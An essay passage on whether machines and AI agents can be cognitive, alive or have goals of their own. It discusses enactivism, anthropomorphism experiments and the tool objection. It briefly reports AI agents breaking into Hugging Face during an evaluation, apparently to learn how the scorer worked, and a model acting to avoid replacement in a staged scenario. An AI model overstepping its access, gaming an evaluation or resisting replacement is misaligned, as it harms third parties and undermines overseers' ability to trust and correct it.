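Tuesday's supercomputer would be a clear example if its agent controlled the computer's own cooling instead of a reservoir. When a sensor detected rising temperature, the agent would increase the flow of cold water, keeping the computer below its shutdown temperature. But a kettle that switches itself off before it boils dry also seems to satisfy the definition. Excluding the kettle requires another condition, such as flexibility, which the learning agent would still meet. Bitbol and Luisi's requirement would exclude both, because neither has a metabolism. Critics of the life-cognition equation can therefore disagree about whether computers can be cognitive.

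### Barandiaran and Almendros on language models

Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether language models are agents, using three conditions that Barandiaran and other colleagues set out in 2009. An agent has to produce or at least sustain itself as an individual. Its norms (what counts as good or bad for it) have to arise from that process. It also has to be the source of what it does. This last condition is necessary because a movement can serve someone's goals without being their action, as when a nurse turns a hospital patient over.

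They conclude that a language model fails the first condition because it isn't an individual in this sense. People build and maintain it, and its own activity neither sustains nor affects it, since using the model doesn't change its weights. It is also unclear where the individual would be, because the hardware works the same way whatever it calculates, and the model is a fixed set of operations for transforming input text.

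The model also fails the condition about norms, because its standards come from a training objective that others chose and it doesn't degrade if it fails to meet them. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models can often find their own mistakes when asked to but never notice them unprompted. This is no longer true, because models trained to reason step by step now often correct themselves partway through an answer. The pair's main point doesn't depend on it, since a model that corrects itself is still applying a standard it acquired in training.

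Barandiaran and Almendros consider the last condition partly met. A bare model only reacts to a prompt, but with added memory, planning and tools, its earlier outputs can steer its later ones. Even so, they conclude that language models are not autonomous agents but "interlocutor automata", which can hold a conversation and carry out tasks without purposes of their own.

This conclusion is about autonomous agency, which requires more than cognition in the broad sense. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that someone who defines the mind as information processing could comfortably accept language models as agents. Such a person could agree with everything they say about how the models work and still disagree about whether an agent has to make itself. Facts about language models can't settle that disagreement.

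Barandiaran and Almendros allow individuality to arise from habits as well as from metabolism, because habits can form a network that keeps itself going through use. They have animals and people in mind, but their conditions don't seem to rule out a robot whose habits sustained one another in the same way, even if it couldn't replace a worn motor.

### Whether the link to life is only a definition

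Schlicht criticizes enactivism, the school that grew out of Varela's work, for giving cognition exactly the same scope as biology. He argues that a theory of cognition should distinguish what cognitive science studies from what other sciences study, and should leave room for artificial intelligence. If, by definition, only living things can be cognitive, no experiment on a computer could be evidence for or against its being cognitive.

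A theory can allow for artificial cognition without showing that it exists. An enactivist could also argue, drawing on Jonas, that cognition's link to life helps explain why things matter to a system, because nothing can matter to a system that isn't at risk of ceasing to exist.

*Strange (mental) machines*, by Rodriguez-Vergara, Rostowski and Husbands, identifies a gap in this explanation. Enactivists say that an organism evaluates its own condition and acts to stay within safe limits. If blind mechanisms do the evaluating, it is unclear why we should speak of a mind at all, and if something else does it, enactivists have to say what that is. The problem is more serious for those who want to exclude computers from cognition, because a computer can contain blind mechanisms too.

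Rodriguez-Vergara and colleagues propose reserving "cognitive" for living beings. They call the mechanisms that make intelligence possible but don't depend on life "protocognitive". A learning agent could then have a great deal of protocognition and no cognition. This links cognition to life only through a rule about which word to use. Moreno et al. (1997), in *Cognition and Life*, argue more cautiously that cognition "as we know it" arose when an autonomous system developed inside an organism. This is a claim about natural history, and it leaves open whether cognition could arise in another way.

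In *Wetware network-based AI*, Damiano, Fleres and colleagues (2026) propose to test whether a system can be cognitive without being alive by assembling networks of nonliving chemicals that regulate themselves and respond to disturbances in ways that preserve their own organization. They keep the enactivist idea of cognition as sense-making but drop what they call its "biocentric assumptions". The research programme has not yet produced a working system. If it succeeded, it might not produce cognition without life, because a chemical network that maintained itself inside its own boundary would be alive by Maturana and Varela's definition. Success would still refute the idea that cognition requires descent from existing organisms.

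### Reproduction without perception

Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton shows that reproduction can also occur without cognition. The version on a grid of cells follows its description without needing information about its surroundings. If the region where its arm was building already contained a pattern, nothing in the basic design would make the automaton detect it and build elsewhere. It would also make its thousandth copy the same way as its first.

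The automaton processes information, so it is cognitive on the loosest definition. The earlier version, which floats among loose parts, comes a little closer to perception because it tests each part to identify its kind. But it sorts the parts by a fixed procedure that experience does not change.

Someone could add a learning agent to the automaton as the extra component that von Neumann called D. The automaton would then copy the agent along with itself, and it would both reproduce and control its behaviour flexibly. The flexibility would come entirely from D, since the copying parts would work as before. Each offspring would have to start learning from the beginning, because its parent would build it from the description, not from what the parent's D had learned.

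### Which disagreements a test could settle

An engineer, an enactivist and a functionalist could agree about how the reservoir agent's program works and how the water level changes, but still disagree about whether the agent is cognitive because they define the word differently. Disagreement about whether Bourgine and Stewart's membrane is cognitive is also about definitions, since nobody disputes how the membrane behaves. In such cases it is more useful to ask what we need the word "cognitive" for. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent with a reservoir needs to know how well it copes with unexpected events, not whether it makes its own components.

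Engineers could test how well the agent copes with unfamiliar conditions by moving it to a reservoir it has never controlled, or blocking a channel in a way that never occurred during its training, and measuring how quickly it adapts. Researchers can also alter a language model's internal states to find out whether it uses them to solve a problem, which would help show whether the model is working out an answer or looking one up.

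Such tests cannot settle Searle's objection, because he stipulates that the room behaves exactly as a Chinese speaker would. Testing whether minds do something that no computer could do is nearly as hard. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands take that possibility seriously and note that mathematicians have proved limits on computation in models of physical systems but not in nature. Any finite record of what a person says and does could also have come from some program, even if that program were just a very long list of responses, so no such record could prove that a mind does something no computer could.

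The enactivist claim about risk is easier to test if it is a claim about behaviour. Researchers could give two robots the same learning program and task, but make only one of them permanently lose its memory if it runs out of power. If being at risk contributes to cognition, that robot should come to behave differently in ways that its program and training signals don't explain.

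## The objections from anthropomorphism and from machines as tools

Anyone watching those two robots would probably say that one of them was afraid of losing its memory. People readily describe machines this way, and critics object that we see life and minds where there are none. A separate objection is that a machine serves its makers' purposes and has none of its own. This objection would apply even if our impressions of machines were perfectly reliable.

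### What people see in triangles, robots and chatbots

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a silent film, about two and a half minutes long, in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. Only one described the film in geometrical terms. Nearly all the others wrote about people, and two wrote about birds. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, summarise the usual story as pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. When Heider and Simmel ran the film backwards for another group, most viewers still saw characters but agreed less about the plot.

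The students presumably knew that triangles aren't alive. Later experiments tested whether such impressions also affect what people do. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues had 49 people play a game with the iCat, a tabletop robot with a cat's face, and then told them to switch it off with a dial. The robot gave good or bad advice during the game, in an agreeable or disagreeable manner, and always pleaded to stay on. People hesitated about three times as long when the robot had been agreeable and given good advice as when it had been disagreeable and given bad advice.

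Aike Horstmann and her colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2018 with Nao, a small humanoid robot, but let people choose whether to switch it off. For 43 of the 85 participants, the robot made a scripted plea to be left on, saying it was afraid of the dark. Thirteen of them left it on, while all 42 who heard no plea switched it off. If the plea had made no difference, all 13 would have been in the group that heard it by chance about once in 20,000 times. Some of the 13 said they left the robot on because they felt sorry for it, and others said they did so because it had asked them to.

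It is less clear what hesitation measures. Bartneck's participants hesitated longest over the most likeable robot. Horstmann's participants hesitated longest when a robot that had behaved like a machine suddenly objected. Her team suggests that the plea clashed with the impression people had already formed. A pause may therefore show surprise rather than a belief that the robot is alive.

People's answers to surveys about AI consciousness depend heavily on the question. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues surveyed American adults in 2021 and 2023 and published the results in 2025. In 2023, one in five respondents believed that some AI systems were already sentient. In a 2024 study of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having experiences. The second figure is much higher partly because it includes everyone who didn't choose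 the lowest point on the scale. Both figures are about consciousness, and a person might think a chatbot is conscious without thinking it is alive.

The usual explanation is that mistakes of this kind once did little harm. Freire and colleagues describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's proposal that humans evolved an overactive detector of agents because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush. Culture also affects which mental abilities people ascribe to machines. In a study by Nicolas Spatola and colleagues, people judged scenes of humans interacting with robots. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs (beliefs that objects or places can have life or spirit) ascribed more thinking to the robots but no more emotion. Western participants with stronger animistic beliefs ascribed more emotion but no more thinking.

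None of these studies can show what a machine is. Suppose Heider and Simmel had filmed three people from above and replaced each of them with a shape. Viewers might have told the same story, and it would have been true. If the reactions were the same, we couldn't use them to work out which kind of film someone had watched. Similarly, 13 people left Nao on and 30 heard its plea but switched it off anyway, and neither choice is evidence of whether it was alive.

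### Bacteria don't resemble people either

These studies would refute a case for living machines based on how the machines look, but the case can rest on what they do instead. Bacteria have no faces, voices or recognisable emotions, yet biologists count them as living because they take in food, make their own components, repair damage and divide. Someone who looked for the same activities in a machine might misjudge whether it is alive, but wouldn't be treating it as human.

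Freire and colleagues separate anthropomorphism from animism for a similar reason. A person can regard a river as alive without thinking it has a human psychology. Animism may also be a mistake, and a machine that moves by itself can easily seem alive. In both cases, the remedy is to examine the machine rather than rely on the impression.

If we trusted our impressions, we would also miss much of what is alive. A dried tardigrade looks like a speck of dust, and a lichen can pass for a stain on a rock. Gupta and Adami's neural network similarly classified programs as replicators with full confidence although they couldn't copy themselves. Running the programs exposed the errors, and engineers can likewise test whether a machine repairs itself without relying on how lifelike it seems.

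Researchers' vocabulary can still give the impression that programs are alive. The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles argues that observers help construct the field of artificial life through the stories they tell about it. She describes how Thomas Ray, who created Tierra, proposed at a 1994 conference both to preserve biodiversity in Costa Rica's rainforests and to release Tierra on the internet, where it could "breed" new species on computers around the world. Ray saw the two proposals as complementary, which makes sense only to someone who already thinks of the programs as species.

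Restating a claim without its biological words is a good way to check how much of the claim depends on them. A "parasite" in Tierra is a short program that still depends on its neighbour's copying routine, whatever it is called, but "metabolism" in Avida is only a rule for sharing out processor time.

### Why claims about minds are more exposed

We can watch copying and self-repair, but we usually have to infer thinking from behaviour, and we learned to do this by observing humans. Freire and colleagues point out that Descartes accepted only one reliable outward sign of thought, the ability to use words appropriately in an unlimited range of situations. He was confident that no machine would ever have this ability. Alan Turing also gave conversation a central role in 1950, when he proposed asking whether an interrogator could tell a computer from a person by exchanging text with both.

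Language models produce exactly this sign, but they learned to do so from text that people wrote, which weakens it as evidence. If a parrot trained by a doctor says "take two of these and rest", the advice is good, but it is evidence of the doctor's knowledge, not the parrot's. Unlike the parrot, a language model composes new sentences to suit new questions, so its answers are harder to dismiss. Still, people often write phrases such as "I'm worried about that", and a model trained on their writing would produce such phrases whether or not it worried about anything.

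In the 1960s, some users of Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA credited it with understanding, although it worked mainly by turning their statements back into questions. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that this impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a model's accuracy can decline over a long conversation, and that even a consistent model might only produce a stronger version of the same illusion. They call this illusion "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

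They also warn that such attributions are not always mistaken, and their analogy shouldn't persuade us otherwise. A cloud that looks like a face can't do anything else that faces do, whereas a model that seems to reason may also solve the problem. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires whenever that is the best way to predict it. For example, we can predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. This strategy works even when we don't know how the program chooses its moves, so its success isn't evidence either way about whether there is anything more to the "wanting".

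The objection is therefore strongest against claims that a machine understands, wants or fears something, because the evidence for these claims is mostly the machine's verbal output. It is weaker against claims of cognition in the broad sense. For example, researchers can measure how well the reservoir agent adapts without relying on verbal output.

### Whether an AI agent has goals of its own

The objection that machines are tools does not depend on people misjudging machines. A 2026 essay in Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, made this objection about AI agents. The essay was a reply to people who think these agents may be conscious, but most of it is about goals.

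The argument starts from the philosopher Franz Brentano's view that all mental states are about something. Perceiving or thinking about a thing means picking it out, which is a task, and a task needs a goal. So a system has mental states only if it has goals of its own. An AI agent can develop complicated and unexpected sub-goals, but these serve goals that people set and would be "literally meaningless" without them. In football, for example, running past a defender is a sub-goal only if the player is trying to score. Living beings can originate goals because their thinking grew out of keeping their bodies going, which began with regulating food and warmth and later involved pain, pleasure and eventually symbols. AI agents have no such connection to the hardware they depend on.

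An incident from July 2026 is a good test of the claim about sub-goals. During a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Nobody had asked for the break-in, so the sub-goal did not come from a person. But it made sense only because people had set up an evaluation with a score, which fits the essay's claim. "Meaningless" still seems too strong, since METR had to identify the sub-goal to explain the agents' behaviour.

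Freire and colleagues suggest calling such systems "agentic tools". They pursue specified goals with some independence, but their objectives and limits still come from how people design and use them. With this term, we can describe the incident without ascribing human motives to the agents, while still recognizing that they acted without instructions.

A system may still have a goal that someone else set for it. A gardener may plant roses only because the garden's owner wants them, but planting roses is now the gardener's goal too. The essay could answer that the gardener also wants the wages, or takes pride in the work, and so cares about something independently. That is a fair answer, but it makes the argument depend much more on what the system cares about than on where its instructions came from. The only support for saying that machines can't care is that caring arose in living things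 through self-maintenance. Hans Jonas took the same step from need to purpose. It describes one way for goals to arise and doesn't rule out others.

The argument also can't show that a machine isn't alive. Its conclusion that AI agents have no goals of their own rests partly on the premise that they aren't living things, so using that conclusion to prove they aren't alive would be circular. According to the essay, a conscious AI might be possible as an artificial form of life.

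In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender (not the Bender who led *What Lives?*) and her colleagues argued that a language model's text seems coherent because readers automatically imagine someone who meant something by it. On this view people supply the text's meaning, much as they supply a tool's purpose. The essay in Information Age gives the simpler example of a book, which contains words about things but has no goal of referring to anything.

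In an earlier paper, from 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the idea with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It learns the statistical patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't help.

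Current language models do give sensible answers to questions like hers, although they have never met a bear either. They learned from far more text than two islanders could exchange, and that text evidently contains a lot about how the world works. Bender can still say that the models handle only the form of language and that readers provide the meaning. Her account of readers is convincing, and Heider and Simmel's film supports it. But we also have to imagine a mind behind a friend's letter, and then we are right. The fact that readers imagine a mind doesn't show that none was there, so her argument has to rest on how the model produces its text.

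### Yeast, sheepdogs and maize

Being a tool does not exclude being alive, since people use many living organisms as tools. Brewers use yeast to make alcohol, shepherds use dogs to move sheep, and drug companies use bacteria with an added human gene to make insulin. Maize is also alive, though farmers have bred it for so long that it can hardly reproduce without them. Its husk holds the kernels on the cob, and if a whole ear falls to the ground, the seedlings crowd one another out.

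A defender of the objection can reply that these organisms have purposes besides ours. *AI Will Seem to Be Alive*, in The New Atlantis, draws on Aristotle to make this distinction. A living thing can thrive or fail to thrive as the kind of thing it is, so we can tell a healthy ficus from a dying one. A chair or a self-driving car has no flourishing of its own, only a function people gave it for human ends. The essay mentions cattle bred to grow so much muscle that they can't walk, which serves the breeder's purpose extremely well but is bad for the cattle.

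Given the example of cattle, looking for cases where the user's purpose conflicts with the thing's own good seems a more useful test than asking whether the thing is a tool.

| | What people use it for | What it does for itself | Where the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer's yeast | Making alcohol | Feeds, grows and divides | The alcohol can build up until it kills the yeast |
| Sheepdog | Moving sheep | Eats, rests and plays | A shepherd may work an injured dog |
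| Maize | Food | Grows and repairs its tissues | The closed husk suits farmers but traps the seeds |
| Insulin-making bacteria | Insulin | Feed, grow and divide | Making insulin uses resources they need for growth |
| Screwdriver | Turning screws | Nothing | Nowhere |
| Language-model agent | Carrying out tasks | Disputed | Disputed |

A worn tip makes a screwdriver worse for its user, but nothing is good or bad for the screwdriver itself. It is harder to tell whether the same is true of an AI agent. When a language model acts to avoid replacement in a staged scenario, its developer's purpose conflicts with the model's own good only if continuing to run is good for the model, and the scenario can't show whether it is.

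The fact that people use a machine is no evidence that it isn't alive. Most machines do nothing for their own benefit, which does count against their being alive, but that would be equally true of a machine nobody used, such as a lost screwdriver.

### What biologists and computer scientists make of the contrast

Philosophers have often expressed this difference in terms of parts. Immanuel Kant, quoted in the journal Organisms, held that each part of an organism exists because of all the others and for the sake of the others and the whole. The parts of a watch also work together, but one cogwheel does not produce another.

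In Footnotes2Plato's *Taming the Technological Dragon with Michael Levin* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Segall suggests to Levin that this contrast no longer holds, because there are now machines whose parts produce one another and which pursue goals of their own. Whether any machine pursues goals of its own is arguable, but the parts of robots and computers do not produce one another. Even the Truss Links and the cubes from Cornell only join finished parts together. The parts of xenobots do produce one another, but only because they are living cells.

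Levin is also the last author of *Defining Life*, in which Kofman and colleagues publish, largely verbatim, the emails between researchers polled for *What Lives?* Its 33 listed authors include cell biologists, physicists, roboticists and a philosopher of plant behaviour. Several of them have taken very different positions on machines elsewhere.

In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, published in Noema, Levin argues that the slogan "living things are not machines" should be dropped, but that the presumption that they are machines is equally wrong and also holds back research. He sympathises with Rosen, Maturana and Varela, who stressed the creative side of life, and wants to take their view further than many of their followers would. If he is right, "it's only a machine" is a weak objection, because the word "machine" doesn't strictly exclude organisms.

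In a podcast, Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion with Stuart Kauffman and Katherine Peil Kauffman*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman says that von Neumann's self-reproducing constructor is fundamentally wrong as a model of life. He describes organisms as "Kantian wholes", in which the parts exist for and by means of the whole. Von Neumann's machine isn't a whole of this kind, since it takes its parts ready-made from a reservoir.

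Carlos Sonnenschein, also a contributor, argues in a 2026 paper with Andràs Paldi and Ana Soto that the last common ancestor of all life was a minimal autonomous agent that multiplied, varied and moved by default, meaning whenever nothing stopped it. Many biologists have assumed instead that the cells of an animal's body rest until stimulated. The paper is about cells, but it suggests a contrast with tools, which do nothing until someone uses them. But activity by default can't be enough for life, because a program with an endless loop also keeps running until somebody stops it.

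Baluška and Jackson, two more contributors to *What Lives?*, defined life in ways that make a machine's status depend on its makers. The tool objection is similar, but Baluška's definition seems to include machines, since they are constructs of living cells.

Ali Hossaini, who edited the special issue containing the exchange, thinks that otherwise opposing positions in the debate share a mistake, a hidden dualism (Hossaini 2026, *A Valid Theory of Life*). With machines, this dualism might consist in treating life as separable from matter. Someone who thinks a program could be alive on any hardware does this, and so does someone who thinks a machine could match an organism in every physical respect and still lack some inner purpose. Hossaini (2025), in *Special Issue, 'What AI Can Learn from Biology'*, earlier distinguished intelligence, which he associates with information and reasoning,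 from agency, which he associates with a body, judgement and material organisation. He notes that predictions about living machines rely on intelligence. The tool objection is about agency, so better scores on reasoning tests don't answer it.

### Whether a given purpose can become a system's own

A purpose that begins as somebody else's can become an animal's own. People bred sheepdogs to herd for the sake of wool and meat, keeping the dogs that stalked and circled sheep without killing them. The urge to herd is nevertheless the dog's own, and a sheepdog with no sheep may try to herd children or ducks.

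Natural purposes also have a history. The physicist Adam Frank, in *Why organisms are more than machines*, describes and rejects the view that organisms are just robots made of protoplasm and programmed by evolution. But even someone who accepts that view has to admit that a mouse's hunger is its own. The New Atlantis quotes a religious version of the same idea from Thomas Aquinas, who compared nature to a shipbuilder able to give timbers the power to form themselves into a ship. Aquinas thought that God had given every natural thing its end, and that these ends still belonged to the things themselves.

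If the origin of a purpose doesn't decide the matter, something about what the system does now must. The New Atlantis describes a hypothetical colony of self-copying robots sent to fetch an asteroid. The colony would begin to look like artificial life if the robots founded new colonies from local material, if new "queens" adapted their designs to the conditions there, and if decades later the robots had evolved beyond anything their programmers expected.

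Evolution could well remove the purpose that people gave these machines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a colony can double its mass every year but has an instruction to send a fifth of the total back to Earth. It then grows 1.6-fold a year. If a copying error deletes the instruction in one colony, that colony doubles every year, and after ten years its descendants outweigh those of an equal-sized colony that kept the instruction by about nine to one. Something similar happens when manufacturers grow bacteria that carry the gene for a drug on a separate ring of DNA. Cells that lose the ring save resources and tend to outgrow the rest, so manufacturers have to take steps to keep the ring in the population.

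Hintze wanted his self-copying programs to evolve, but 12 populations stopped mutating. In a small way, those lineages departed from their maker's purpose, but it is hard to say that any single program had acquired a purpose of its own. No program benefited from leaving exact copies, since a program that leaves no copies at all suffers no damage.

A lineage can therefore lose the purpose people gave it without any of its members having a good of its own. A mule, by contrast, has a good of its own but almost never has descendants. For one of the asteroid robots to have a good of its own, it would have to do something for itself, such as leaving its cargo and smelting metal for a new arm because it would soon stop working without one.
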